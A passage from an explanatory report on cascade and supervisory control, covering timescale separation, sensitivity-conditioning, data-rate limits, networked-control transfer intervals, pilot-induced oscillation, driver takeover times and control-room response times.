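The term can also be too large for the actuator. In the vessel, it is 1/R times as strong as the inner loop's own correction of z, which makes it a tenth as strong at R = 10 but four times as strong at R = 0.25. It is therefore largest where separation is missing, and Picallo and colleagues warn that a saturated actuator may be unable to deliver it. They suggest slowing the outer loop until the term fits within the actuator's limits.

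This limit matters most for a runaway process. The earlier runaway example is unstable with an inner time constant of 2, however the outer loop is tuned. Sensitivity-conditioning moves the poles to −1 and −0.5 by changing what the inner actuator does. If the actuator reaches its limit, the extra correction stops and the variable can run away again.

In the simulated power converter, adding the term stabilised the design with a gain ratio of 1.7 and made the design with a ratio of 3.3 perform well. Raising the inner gains reduced the overshoot further, so separation remained useful even with the term.

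In a stack of loops, each faster loop has to anticipate every slower one. Five loops form ten such pairs, and each pair may need its own sensitivity, although many of these sensitivities are zero in a simple chain.

### Backstepping and model-based cascades

Backstepping, an older method for nonlinear systems, starts from the same idea. The engineer first designs the outer controller as if the inner variable could take any value at once, which gives a formula for the desired inner value. The inner controller then drives the actual variable towards that value and cancels the effect of changes in the desired value. In cascade control, this formula is the target that the outer controller sets, and Picallo and colleagues find that their method is then equivalent to backstepping, apart from an extra proportional term.

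Backstepping requires a formula for the inner steady state, whereas sensitivity-conditioning needs only derivatives at the current point. Sensitivity-conditioning can therefore be used when no formula is available, as in bilevel optimisation, where an outer problem chooses x and an inner problem finds the best z for that x. In a small numerical example without sensitivity-conditioning, the searches failed to converge when the inner one was twice as fast as the outer one, and converged with oscillation when it was four times as fast. With sensitivity-conditioning, they converged quickly at equal speeds.

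According to some textbooks, the inner dynamics need not be faster than the outer if the engineer modifies the structure of the cascade. The claim probably goes back to Coleman Brosilow and Babu Joseph's *Techniques of Model-Based Control* (2002), which uses internal model control to design cascades. The controller runs a model alongside the real process and feeds back only the difference between the measured and predicted outputs. If the model is exact and nothing disturbs the process, that difference is zero, so there is no active feedback that could oscillate, provided the process is stable by itself.

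Suppose the vessel has a time constant of 20 minutes and its jacket loop one of 10 minutes, and the engineer wants the temperature to respond like two lags of 5 minutes each. The controller has to cancel both slow lags, so after a setpoint change it first moves the jacket target 20 × 10/5² = 8 times as far as the final change. The modified structure is stable, but it drives the slow inner loop much harder and depends on an accurate model. For this type of design, a dead time missing from the model causes instability once it exceeds about 2.7 times the chosen lag, or about 14 minutes here. If the engineer asked for lags of 1 minute, the first move would be 200 times the final change, and a missing dead time of more than about 2.7 minutes would cause instability.

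The textbook claim is correct in this limited sense: the engineer can give up the inner loop's speed advantage, but only with a good model and a powerful actuator.

### Proofs for one-way cascades

Some stability proofs assume no difference in speed, but assume instead that influence runs in only one direction. Welde, Kvalheim and Kumar (2023), in *A Compositional Approach to Certifying the Almost Global Asymptotic Stability*, study systems of the form

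dx/dt = f(x, y) and dy/dt = g(y).

The inner state y affects the outer state x, but x does not affect y. Their theorem has four main conditions:

- The inner system settles from almost every starting state.
- The outer system does the same when the inner state is at rest.
- The outer system, with the inner one at rest, has no recurrent behaviour such as cycles. It has only equilibria, and small deviations from each of them grow or shrink exponentially.
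- The combined motion stays bounded from every starting state in which the inner system settles.

The combined system then settles from almost every starting state. There can be exceptions, such as a pendulum balanced exactly upright, which would stay there. For many rotating bodies, including free-flying robots, every smooth controller has such exceptions.

The proof starts with the inner system, whose state settles regardless of what the outer system does. Its disturbance to the outer system therefore dies out, and as it does, the outer system behaves more and more as it would with the inner state at rest. The outer system's motion is bounded, so it approaches one of its equilibria, and only exceptional starting states lead to an unstable one.

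Welde and colleagues illustrate this with two pendulum-like systems:

θ″ = −(sin θ + θ′)·cos 2φ and φ″ = −(sin φ + φ′).

The inner angle φ behaves like a damped pendulum. If φ were held at 90 degrees, cos 2φ would be −1, and the forces that normally bring θ to rest would push θ away without limit. But φ does not stay there, and the theorem covers the two angles together even though neither is faster than the other.

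In dynamical systems theory, a "cascade" is a one-way connection, but in cascade control the inner loop's target depends on the outer state. The theorem therefore does not apply directly to an ordinary cascade controller. It could apply where the inner target follows a fixed timetable, or where feedforward has made the inner loop's error independent of the outer state. Exact sensitivity-conditioning achieves this independence in the vessel, where the rate of change of the gap z − x depends only on the gap itself.

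The theorem also doesn't limit how far the outer variable can move before it settles. In the pendulum example, the reversed forces would act on θ for longer if the inner system were slow. To show that the motion stays bounded at all, Welde and colleagues use a Lyapunov function for the outer system to limit how fast the connecting term may grow.

### One controller instead of two

Merging the layers into a single controller removes the need for one to be faster than the other. Economic model predictive control does this with a model of the whole plant. At each step, the controller predicts how the plant would respond to different sequences of valve movements and finds the sequence with the lowest operating cost over some horizon. It applies the first movement, takes new measurements and repeats the calculation. The controller passes no setpoint to an inner loop, and it can account for valve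 limits in advance.

Skogestad objects to treating such controllers as a general replacement for layered ones. They need a detailed dynamic model of the process, which is expensive to obtain and maintain. With layers of simple controllers, engineers can control a complex plant with much less information, tuning one loop at a time.

The merged controller also loses the inner loop's quick correction of a sticking or worn valve. The optimiser has to detect the fault and update its model, or its predictions will be wrong. Many plants therefore keep the fast inner loops and use a predictive controller to set their targets, so the speed separation between the loops and the controller matters again.

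### Microgrids with the faster loop outside

A direct-current microgrid is a small network of generators, batteries and loads, such as the one on a ship. Each generator's inner controller adjusts the generator's voltage to bring its current to a target. In the outer loop, neighbouring generators exchange messages to agree on what share of its rated current each should supply.

Engineers usually make this outer loop the slower one. In *Stability of DC Microgrids with Nested Nonlinear Control Frameworks*, Skaga, Sadabadi and Bergna-Diaz (2025) instead assume that the communicating outer loop is much faster than both the inner controllers and the electrical network. They also assume that messages travel in both directions and that every generator is connected to all the others, directly or through its neighbours.

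The proof depends on timescale separation as much as the usual one does, but here the outer loop is the fast one. In the singular perturbation analysis, the reduced system therefore describes how voltages and currents move once the generators' shares have settled. The proof establishes exponential stability from every starting state when the outer loop is fast enough.

The stability condition also requires a permanent leak in each inner controller, a term that keeps pulling its accumulated error towards a fixed value. With the first settings Skaga and colleagues tried on a simulated 48-volt network, the leak coefficient would have needed to be at least 349.5. A leak that large would have shortened the inner controllers' effective time constant from 1 millisecond to about 3 microseconds, making them faster than the outer loop and violating the main assumption.

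A lower integral gain reduced the required coefficient to 6.45. The inner time constant was then about 0.16 milliseconds, while the outer loop's two time constants were 0.01 and 0.1 milliseconds. The 0.1 millisecond constant is only 1.6 times faster than the inner controllers, which is hard to reconcile with "much faster". Skaga and colleagues argue that their estimate of the inner time constant is conservative, and support the choice with simulations and the poles of the linearised system.

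The leak makes current sharing less accurate because it prevents the inner controllers from removing their error completely. The currents deviated from their intended shares by up to 42% under extreme load changes. When loads changed by at most 50%, the deviations stayed within the 5% target, except for a 9.8% deviation when the largest generator was disconnected.

Communication delays of 0.1 and 0.2 milliseconds at two generators caused no visible harm. A delay of 2 milliseconds at one generator made the voltages of all four oscillate permanently. Yet the linearised model stayed stable when Skaga and colleagues increased the outer time constants, throughout the range they tried. A longer time constant slows communication but, unlike a pure delay, also weakens fast signals, so a network that tolerates longer time constants may still fail when messages arrive late.

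Skaga, Sadabadi and Bergna-Diaz (2025) treat the usual order in a companion paper, *Large-Signal Stability Guarantees for a DC Microgrid with Nested Nonlinear Distributed Control*, where they assume that communication is much slower than the electrical network and the inner controllers. They again prove that the system is stable if the separation is large enough, under different conditions on the controllers. The two proofs are compatible because they concern somewhat different controllers at opposite extremes of relative speed, but neither covers the range where the speeds are similar.

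*DC Microgrids with Nested Nonlinear Distributed Control* (Skaga, Sadabadi and Bergna-Diaz, 2026) describes both earlier results as relatively conservative. Its new design places the speed requirement on the inner controllers alone, so communication no longer has to be faster or slower than the electrical network. The design still needs some separation, as well as extra leaks and a new term that couples the communicated values to the voltages. Because of this term, the controller no longer keeps the voltages strictly within their limits, although a small coefficient makes the effect slight.

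### What each design needs and how it fails

Designs that rely on measurements adjust automatically to some changes in the equipment, while those that rely on a model keep using the old model until somebody updates it.

| Design | What it needs | What happens when this is missing or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Slower outer loop | Both closed-loop time constants | The loops oscillate again if changing gains reduce R |
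| Faster inner loop | Better equipment, and the inner dead time | The inner loop itself oscillates if its tuning is too tight for the dead time |
| External-reset feedback | An accurate, fast measurement of the inner variable | The outer variable settles away from its setpoint |
| Sensitivity-conditioning | The outer state's rate of change, the slope of the inner steady state, and the actuator's effect | Damping falls; stability may be lost if the added term is much too weak or the actuator saturates |
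| Backstepping | The same, plus a formula for the inner steady state | Cancellation is incomplete, with similar effects |
| Internal model control | Dynamic models of both processes | An unmodelled dead time can cause instability, sooner in faster designs |
| One-way cascade | An inner system that does not respond to the outer one, and bounded motion | The proof no longer applies, even if the system happens to be stable |
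| Merged controller | A dynamic model of the whole plant | Wrong predictions lead to wrong valve movements, with no inner loop to correct them |
| Microgrid with a faster outer loop | Very fast communication and a sufficient leak | Late messages can cause permanent oscillation |

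## How slow a supervisor that acts at intervals may be

Every design so far assumes that the inner loop reaches the setpoint the outer loop gives it. If it does, slowing the outer loop makes control worse but never unstable, except when the process runs away. The assumption fails when the inner loop cannot detect its own error. If the steam-flow meter drifts until it reads 10% too high, the flow controller holds the reading on target while the real flow stays too low, and only the temperature controller can detect the problem. In the vessel, such an error levels off by itself. Other errors keep growing, as when a reaction runs away or an AI agent builds further work on a wrong premise, and these limit how long the outer controller may wait between actions.

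### An error that doubles between corrections

Suppose an error doubles every D hours, and a supervisor who comes by every T hours removes 90% of whatever has built up. In one round the error grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) and then shrinks to a tenth, so it changes by the factor 0.1 · 2^(T/D). It shrinks from round to round only if this factor is below 1, which requires

T < D · log2(10) ≈ 3.3·D.

If the error doubles every hour, the supervisor must correct it at least every 3 hours and 19 minutes. More thorough corrections allow a longer interval, but the gain is only logarithmic.

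| Share of the error that each correction removes | Longest interval |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0·D |
| 75% | 2.0·D |
| 90% | 3.3·D |
| 99% | 6.6·D |
| 99.9% | 10·D |

Each further tenfold reduction in the error left after a correction adds another 3.3 doubling times to the permitted interval. If the error starts doubling twice as fast, the permitted interval halves, and the supervisor would have to remove 99% of the error at each correction instead of 90% to restore it.

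A supervisor close to the limit keeps the error bounded but very large. Suppose each correction again removes 90% of the error, but small new errors also arrive at a steady rate and grow like the old ones. The table shows the error just before each correction, once it has stopped changing from round to round. The unit is the amount of new error that arrives in one doubling time.

| Interval between corrections | Error just before a correction |
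|---|---|
| 0.5·D | 0.7 |
| 1·D | 1.8 |
| 2·D | 7.2 |
| 3·D | 50 |
| 3.3·D | about 850 |

As with the minimum ratio, the stability limit is far from a desirable setting. An interval of one or two doubling times also leaves room for a missed round. If the supervisor misses a round, the error grows for 2T before the next correction. When T is above 1.66·D, that correction leaves more error than the previous one did.

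### Corrections that arrive late

The supervisor in this model sees the current error and removes most of it on the spot. Suppose instead that the correction is continuous but late. The error x grows at the rate a, and the controller pushes back in proportion to what the error was θ hours ago:

dx/dt = a·x(t) − k·x(t − θ).

The push must at least match the growth, so k has to exceed a. But too strong a push makes the loop oscillate, because it keeps acting on an error that has already gone. At the edge of instability, x swings steadily at some frequency ω, and inserting such a swing into the equation gives

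k·cos(ωθ) = a and k·sin(ωθ) = ω.

Dividing the second by the first leaves tan(ωθ)/(ωθ) = 1/(aθ). The tangent of an angle between zero and a quarter of a cycle is always larger than the angle, so the left side exceeds 1. An upper limit on k that leaves room above a therefore exists only if

aθ < 1.

Hwang and Hwang derive the same limit in *On Stabilization of First-Order Plus Dead-Time Unstable Processes Using PID Controllers*, though others had found it earlier. Since a = ln 2/D, where D is the doubling time, the delay must stay below 1.44 doubling times.

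| Delay θ | aθ | Usable range of k |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29·D | 0.2 | a to 7.2a |
| 0.72·D | 0.5 | a to 2.5a |
| 1.15·D | 0.8 | a to 1.38a |
| 1.30·D | 0.9 | a to 1.17a |
| 1.44·D | 1 | none |

Near the limit, the controller has to match the growth rate of the process almost exactly. At aθ = 0.9, no setting chosen for the expected growth rate would stabilize a process that grows 20% faster than expected.

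A controller that also reacts to how fast the error is changing can tolerate more delay. Hwang and Hwang prove that this derivative action raises the limit on aθ to 1 + kd, where kd, the scaled strength of the derivative action, must stay below 1. The limit can therefore almost double, to 2.9 doubling times. Integral action reduces the tolerable delay, and a higher integral gain reduces it further.

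### Acting on last week's report

Old information causes trouble even when the error does not grow. Suppose a factory's output is 100 units above plan. Each Monday a manager reads a report on the week before last week's changes took hold, and orders a correction equal to a fraction k of the reported error. If e(n) is the error in week n,

e(n+1) = e(n) − k·e(n−1).

With k = 1 the manager corrects the whole reported error. The weekly errors are then 100, 100, 0, −100, −100 and 0, and this six-week cycle repeats indefinitely. In the third week the error is zero, but the report still shows 100, so the manager corrects the same error again.

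| Share of the reported error corrected | Overshoot | Weeks until the error stays below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 27 |
| 25% | none | 8 |
| 50% | 25% | 10 |
| 75% | 69% | 21 |
| 100% | 100% | never |

The loop settles if the fraction k is above 0 and below 1, and its swings grow if k is above 1. The largest k that avoids oscillation is 1/4, because the roots of z² − z + k = 0 are real only when 1 − 4k is not negative. The corresponding expression for the two ideal loops was 1 − 4/R, so this limit matches the earlier ratio of 4.

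The manager can also keep a list of corrections already ordered and subtract from each report those it does not yet reflect. The full correction then works the first time, because subtracting the 100 already ordered from the 100 in the second Monday's report leaves nothing to correct. This method relies on a very small process model and, like the model-based designs for cascades, it fails if the model is wrong, in this case if the staff did not carry out the corrections as ordered.

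If the error also grows by a factor G each week, the equation becomes e(n+1) = G·e(n) − k·e(n−1), which is stable only for k between G − 1 and 1. No such k exists once G reaches 2. A supervisor who simply corrects a share of the error in an old report must therefore act more often than once per doubling time. With current information and 90% corrections, the supervisor could wait up to 3.3 doubling times between corrections.

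### How much information the corrections must carry

A supervisor can visit often enough and still learn too little at each visit. Nair, Evans and colleagues ask in *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems* how few bits per unit of time a feedback channel can carry and still stabilise a given system. For linear systems, the data-rate theorem gives the answer, and its simplest case follows from a halving argument.

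Suppose an error is known only to lie between −1 and 1, and it doubles every hour. After an hour it lies between −2 and 2. The sensor then sends the controller one bit, which identifies the half of that range that contains the error. The controller shifts the process so that the middle of that half moves to zero, and the error again lies between −1 and 1. One bit an hour is therefore just enough to keep the uncertainty from growing. To reduce the uncertainty, or to absorb any new disturbance, the channel has to carry more than one bit an hour.

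With several independent errors, the requirements add up. An error that doubles every hour and another that doubles every 20 minutes together need more than 1 + 3 = 4 bits an hour, while errors that fade by themselves need none. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) gives the general form for noise-free linear systems, in which the smallest sufficient capacity is the sum of the logarithms of the unstable eigenvalues. These are the factors by which the growing parts of the state multiply in each step. The paper credits Tatikonda and Mitter with a more general version, and Nair and Evans with one for noisy systems whose mean squared error has to stay bounded.

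More computing power does not lower the required rate, because the theorem in Caltech's *Lecture quantization* already allows unlimited memory and processing for the encoder at the sensor and the decoder at the controller. A report, however long, counts toward that rate only to the extent that it reduces uncertainty about the growing error.

The limit of 3.3·D from the first model is a special case. A correction that may leave up to a tenth of the error, in either direction, narrows the range tenfold, which takes log2(10) ≈ 3.3 bits. Growth over an interval T uses up T/D bits, so the two balance at T ≈ 3.3·D.

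### The maximum allowable transfer interval

Engineers who run control loops over shared or wireless networks must decide how rarely a sensor may report. Between transmissions, the controller uses the last value it received. The survey *Wireless Network Design for Control Systems* (2017) defines the maximum allowable transfer interval, or MATI, as the longest interval between transmissions for which stability can be guaranteed. The maximum allowable delay limits how late a message may arrive, and engineers can trade one limit against the other.

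*Data-driven analysis and control of continuous-time systems under aperiodic sampling* (2020) defines the true limit, the maximum sampling interval, as the largest h for which the loop is stable under every sequence of samples with gaps no longer than h. The MATI is a guaranteed value and may be much shorter than this limit.

The standard calculation resembles the search for ε*. In the notation of *New Results for Networked Control of Nonlinear Plants Subject to Transmission Delays* (2026), L measures how fast the error in the controller's information can grow by itself, and γ measures how strongly that error feeds back through the process. For one channel without delay, an auxiliary variable φ falls according to

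dφ/dt = −2L·φ − γ·(φ² + 1).

If a transmission leaves a fraction λ of the information error, the MATI is the time φ takes to fall from 1/λ to λ. For the growing process above, with k = 2a and transmissions that remove the whole information error, L and γ both equal k, so the guaranteed interval is 1/k, or 0.72 doubling times. Holding a correction for a time T multiplies the error by 2 − e^(aT). The magnitude of this factor stays below 1 until e^(aT) reaches 3, so the true limit is 1.58 doubling times, more than twice the guaranteed interval.

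A chemical batch reactor with two sensors has long been the benchmark in this field. *Networked control systems in the presence of scheduling protocols and communication delays* (2014) guarantees its stability for a MATI plus delay of 0.035 time units. The delay is 0.01, which leaves a guaranteed interval of 0.025. The reactor's equations allow a rough estimate of the true limit. The faster of the two feedback paths corrects its measurement at a rate of about 15.7 per time unit, so a correction held for longer than 2/15.7 = 0.127 time units overshoots by more than the original error. If the two sensors take turns, each sends only every second transmission, so the limit on the interval between transmissions is halved to about 0.064.

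| Batch reactor | Interval between transmissions |
|---|---|
| Published guarantee, with delays up to 0.01 | 0.025 |
| True limit, estimated by hand | about 0.064 |

The estimate leaves out the weaker connections between the two paths. In this approximation, delays of up to 0.01 do not shorten the limit. According to the published analysis, a discrete-time method gives longer intervals.

In *Emulation-based Stabilization for Networked Control Systems with Stochastic Channels* (2024), the reactor's guaranteed interval grows with the probability that a transmission succeeds. Simulations in *Stabilizing Transmission Intervals for Nonlinear Delayed Networked Control Systems [Extended Version]* (2016) show that a controller can wait much longer between reports if it uses a model to predict the process than if it holds the last value. In the same paper, the longest allowable interval is shorter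 when the delay varies up to some maximum than when it is constant at that maximum.

An unreliable channel can also limit how long the sampling period may be. *Integrated Stabilization Policy over a Software Defined Network* (2018) considers an error that grows at a rate of 0.25, and so doubles every 2.8 time units. When the network's combined service rate, which measures how readily it delivers messages, is 0.4, no controller can stabilise the system with a sampling period above 0.857, less than a third of the doubling time. When the service rate is 1, any sampling period can work if the controller applies its commands at a suitable time.

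Systems with a fast and a slow part need a separate limit for each. *Stabilization of singularly perturbed networked control systems over a single channel* (2025) shows that one such system, whose parts share a channel, is stable if slow messages come between 324.1 and 360.1 milliseconds apart and fast ones at most 18 milliseconds apart. ε must also be below 0.0162, which means a separation ratio above 62. Like the other values of ε*, this bound is sufficient but probably much stricter than necessary.

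### Layers that plan, track and correct at different rates

With more than two loops, a designer also has to decide what information the layers should exchange. In *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture*, Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024) start with the problem of finding a controller that meets a goal stated in formal logic, obeys the physics and stays within safety limits. They split it into three smaller problems, solved at different rates, by giving each layer its own copy of the system's state and letting the copies differ slightly.

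| Layer | Pace | What it passes down | What comes back up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision making | Slowest | A discrete plan, such as a list of places to visit | The current state |
| Trajectory planning | Intermediate | A reference trajectory and a feedforward command | The state and the tracking error |
| Feedback control | Fastest, often above 1,000 updates a second in robots | Commands to the motors | Sensor readings |

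In the running example, a small wheeled robot has to visit a circle in the middle of a square and then go to the upper right corner. The decision layer divides the square into a 14 × 14 grid and chooses a sequence of cells. The planner draws a smooth path through them and redraws it at each step from the robot's measured position. It keeps the path 0.05 units inside the permitted area because the feedback layer may let the robot stray that far from the path.

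The size of this margin depends on the separation between the layers. Suppose the planner never lets the robot approach an obstacle faster than α times the remaining distance, and the feedback layer makes any error in velocity fade at the rate λ. Matni and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe if λ exceeds α and its initial distance from the obstacle is at least

K·M·(initial velocity error)/(λ − α).

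K measures how strongly the safety margin depends on position, and M allows for the velocity error rising before it fades. With K = M = 1, α = 1 per second and a velocity error of 0.2 metres a second, the robot needs a distance of 5 centimetres if λ is 5 and 1 metre if λ is 1.2. Below λ = 1, the theorem gives no guarantee at any distance.

Both layers seem to contribute in practice, though the evidence is small counts from one robot. A four-legged robot crossing stepping stones missed no stone in 140 steps when both the planning layer and the feedback layer had a safety constraint. It failed five times with the constraint in the feedback layer alone and six times with it in the planning layer alone.

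The framework also quantifies a trade-off between speed and accuracy. In a simplified model, the state multiplies by a in every step and a disturbance of size up to 1 hits it. The controller sends R bits per step, and T is the net delay, meaning the delay of the correction minus any advance warning of the disturbance. If |a| is below 2^R, the smallest worst-case error that any controller can achieve is

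1 + |a| + … + |a|^(T−1) + |a|^T/(2^R − |a|)

for a positive net delay, and 1/(2^R − |a|) if the warning comes early enough to cover the delay. If |a| is 2^R or more, no controller can stabilise the system, in agreement with the data-rate theorem. For a state that doubles in each step, the formula gives:

| Net delay in steps | 2 bits per step | 4 bits per step | Unlimited bits |
|---|---|---|---|
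| 0 or less | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 7.6 | 7 |
| 6 | 95 | 68 | 63 |

Extra accuracy helps most when there is advance warning, and does little to make up for a long delay. The error stays finite at every delay because the controller in this theorem knows the process exactly and remembers everything it has sent, so it can predict the present state from old data. Proportional correction fails once the delay exceeds 1.44 doubling times. Even the theorem's controller can't predict disturbances it has not seen, and their effects keep doubling until the correction arrives.

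In real hardware, speed and accuracy compete for the same resources. A nerve of a given thickness can hold a few thick fibres, which are fast, or many thin ones, which carry more information but more slowly. Matni and colleagues model this as R = λ·Ts, where Ts is the signalling delay and λ now stands for the resources available. With λ = 0.1 and a = 1, the worst-case error is:

| Signalling delay in steps | Error from delay | Error from coarse signals | Total |
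|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 13.9 | 14.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6.7 | 8.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.1 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.3 | 20.3 |

A single channel has to compromise between speed and precision, here at a delay of about four steps, but two different channels can do better than any such compromise. A mountain biker sees a bend in the trail well in advance, so vision can be slow and precise, while bumps arrive without warning and need fast reflexes, even if they are crude. The optic nerve has about a million fibres with a mean diameter of 0.64 micrometres, while the nerve that carries the sense of balance has about 20,000 thicker, faster fibres, averaging 2.88 micrometres.

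For a slow supervisor, then, the relevant delay is its reaction time minus the advance warning it gets. A supervisor who needs a day to react can still handle a problem announced two days ahead, but needs a faster layer below to handle problems that arrive without warning. Matni and colleagues note that the biker's arrangement would fail if the trail changed faster than vision could follow. They have no quantitative method for deciding how many layers a system needs or what the layers should exchange.

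### A supervisor who changes course too often

Intervals can also be too short when other people or machines carry out the corrections. Kuphaldt's textbook chapter *Cascade Control*, which treats a cascade as a form of delegation, describes a supervisor who gives new orders so often that the staff always lag behind the latest ones. A subordinate who completes a task without further guidance relieves the supervisor of its details, but the supervisor then has to think further ahead than the time the subordinates need to finish.

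The two limits together define a window. Suppose subordinates carry out orders with a time constant τc2, and the supervisor lets each order settle for four time constants, in line with the minimum ratio of 4, before judging the result. If an error that the subordinates cannot see doubles every D, and each correction removes 90% of it, the interval T has to satisfy

4·τc2 ≤ T < 3.3·D.

Such a T exists only if D is longer than 1.2·τc2. For a team with a time constant of one day, the supervisor should wait at least four days between changes of direction. If the hidden error doubles every week, any interval from 4 to 23 days keeps it bounded. If it doubles every day, the upper limit is 3.3 days and no interval satisfies both conditions. The actual range is narrower, because the error keeps growing while the team carries out the correction.

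## People as the outer loop

When the supervisor is a person, most of the delay in these formulas is human response time. It ranges from a few tenths of a second, for a pilot already watching an error with a hand on the stick, to half an hour or more, for a team that has to work out what has gone wrong. If a machine responds about as fast as the person steering it, the two can oscillate together, and if it responds much faster, it can cause damage before anyone understands the problem.

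### Steering an aircraft

A pilot keeping an aircraft's nose on a target watches the error and moves the stick to reduce it. In the 1960s the engineer Duane McRuer and his colleagues found that people adapt this behaviour to the vehicle. If the stick sets a rate of turn, the pilot moves it in proportion to the error. If the vehicle responds more sluggishly, the pilot also reacts to how fast the error is changing. If the vehicle follows the stick immediately, the pilot smooths the stick movements.

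In all three cases, pilot and aircraft together behave almost alike near the crossover frequency, at which the loop returns a correction exactly as large as the error. This is McRuer's crossover model. MathWorks, in the documentation of a pilot-simulation block, gives it as

Yp·Yc = ωc·e^(−τs)/s,

where Yp stands for the pilot, Yc for the aircraft, ωc for the crossover frequency and τ for the delay in the pilot's nerves and muscles. Written out for the error x, it becomes

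dx/dt = −ωc·x(t − τ).

This is the late correction from the previous section, for an error that does not grow by itself. The accumulation already lags by a quarter of a cycle, so by the half-cycle argument used earlier for dead time, the loop is stable only if the delay adds less than another quarter at the crossover frequency:

ωc·τ < π/2 ≈ 1.57.

With a delay of 0.3 seconds, ωc must stay below 5.2 radians per second. At that limit, the aircraft oscillates with a period of 4τ, or 1.2 seconds. Only the delay changes in the table. The value of ωc stays at 4 radians per second, which means the pilot intends to remove 63% of an error in a quarter of a second.

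| Total delay | ωc·τ | What happens to a swing in one cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 s or less | 0.37 or less | no oscillation |
| 0.3 s | 1.2 | it shrinks to 44% of its size |
| 0.39 s | 1.57 | it keeps its size |
| 0.5 s | 2.0 | it grows by a factor of 1.9 |

These are the limits found earlier for an inner loop that is a pure delay, with 1/ωc as the outer time constant.

MathWorks warns that the model is valid only around the crossover frequency and not for sudden inputs such as a step. The stability limit lies within the range where the model is valid, but the model is of little use for describing a pilot who is startled or has just looked up from a map.

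### Oscillations that include the pilot

The last row of the table describes a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's own corrections make the aircraft swing. The pilot in that row behaves exactly as in the second row, where the swings die away. The extra 0.2 seconds could come from the aircraft's computers, its actuators or its structure.

A pilot in this situation sees the error growing and naturally corrects harder, which raises ωc and makes the oscillation worse. Easing off the stick would usually help, but with a 0.5-second delay each full oscillation lasts 1.9 seconds, and close to the ground the pilot may have time for only two or three.

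The extra lag may appear only when the pilot makes a large correction. Like the motor on the steam valve, a control surface has a maximum speed, so it follows small commands promptly but lags behind large ones. An aircraft can therefore handle well on ordinary flights and go out of control the first time an emergency requires a large correction.

Engineers attribute two well-known accidents largely to this effect. In April 1992 the YF-22, the prototype of an American fighter, began to pitch up and down just above the runway at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The pilot's corrections required the tail surfaces to move faster than they could. After several swings the aircraft hit the runway on its belly, but the pilot survived.

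In August 1993 a Swedish JAS 39 Gripen crashed during a flying display over Stockholm after its pilot made large, rapid stick movements. He ejected safely. The Gripen is unstable in pitch by design, so its computer has to stabilise it, using the same control surfaces that the pilot uses to steer. Once those surfaces were moving at full speed, the pilot's commands and the computer's corrections both took effect late. Saab, the manufacturer, later changed the software so that a surface moving at its maximum speed reverses as soon as the command does.

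### Taking back control of a car

McRuer's pilot is already steering, but a driver whose car has been steering itself first has to notice that something is wrong, look at the road, decide what to do and get hands and feet back to the controls. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) collected 129 experiments on how long this takes, measured from a warning or a critical event on the road to the driver's first braking, steering or button press.

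Across 520 experimental conditions with 4,556 participants, mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds, about nine times the 0.3-second delay assumed for the pilot. The means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from drivers given a 60-second countdown, so it does not measure how fast they could have acted.

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiments:

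| Condition | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic around | +0.49 s |
| Watching or reading something, hands free | +0.29 s |
| A warning, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Audible warning, compared with a visual one only | −1.41 s |

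The rows for closed eyes, traffic and audible warnings are each based on five or fewer studies. The effect of available time is among the most consistent results. Drivers given more time check their mirrors and adjust their seat before they take over, so the figures reflect both how fast drivers can respond and how fast they choose to. A fast response can be a bad sign, since in some experiments drivers under time pressure braked or steered dangerously hard.

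A designer cannot use the mean of 2.72 seconds as a safety limit, because a large share of drivers need longer. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was typically 1.123 times the median, which allows a rough estimate of how long the slowest drivers take. If individual times are lognormally distributed with that ratio, one driver in 100 needs more than 7.4 seconds and one in 1,000 needs more than 10.7. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 90 metres in 2.72 seconds and 250 metres in 7.4 seconds.

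Two earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues summarise reached similar figures by other methods. One judged less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and the other judged 10 seconds adequate. The real tail is probably longer than the lognormal estimate, because reported means leave out drivers who never reacted, most participants had practice from taking over several times, and nearly all of the experiments used simulators. Zhang and colleagues decline to derive a safe time budget from their data.

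*Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, a review with a meta-analysis, also finds that the time budget, repeated exposure and handheld tasks matter, and adds silent failures, in which the automation stops working without warning. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, estimates that takeover alerts shorten takeover time by 64.7% and head-up displays by 14.8%. It also associates heavier traffic with faster takeovers, whereas Zhang and colleagues found slower ones. Both effects are plausible, since heavier traffic makes a situation more urgent but gives the driver more to check.

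### Half an hour in a control room

A driver who takes over usually sees the obstacle, but operators of a nuclear power station may face dozens of alarms at once, several caused by the same fault. The wrong action can also make an accident worse. Nuclear engineers therefore allow operators minutes to respond, rather than the seconds that car designers allow drivers.

A long-standing German rule calls for automatic protection systems to control an accident for the first 30 minutes without operator action. The American standard for operator response times, ANSI/ANS-58.8, allows time for diagnosis, which varies with the kind of event, plus time for each manipulation the operators must carry out.

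Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's 1983 handbook of human reliability, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, estimates how a control-room team's risk of failing to diagnose a single abnormal event falls with time.

| Time since the first clear signal | Chance that the team has not yet diagnosed the event |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | practically certain |
| 10 minutes | 1 in 10 |
| 20 minutes | 1 in 100 |
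| 30 minutes | 1 in 1,000 |
| 60 minutes | 1 in 10,000 |

These estimates are expert judgements with wide margins of error, not counts of real accidents. Unlike a mean takeover time, they indicate how long the slowest teams may need. Reducing the chance of failure from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000 requires tripling the time allowed.

The two intervals to compare here are the time to intervene and the time to harm. The time to intervene is how long people need to notice a fault, understand it, decide what to do, and make the stop or correction take effect. The time to harm runs from the start of the wrong course of action to irreversible damage. The German rule requires the plant to extend the time to harm beyond 30 minutes and does not require operators to act faster. In electronic markets, the time to harm has been far shorter.

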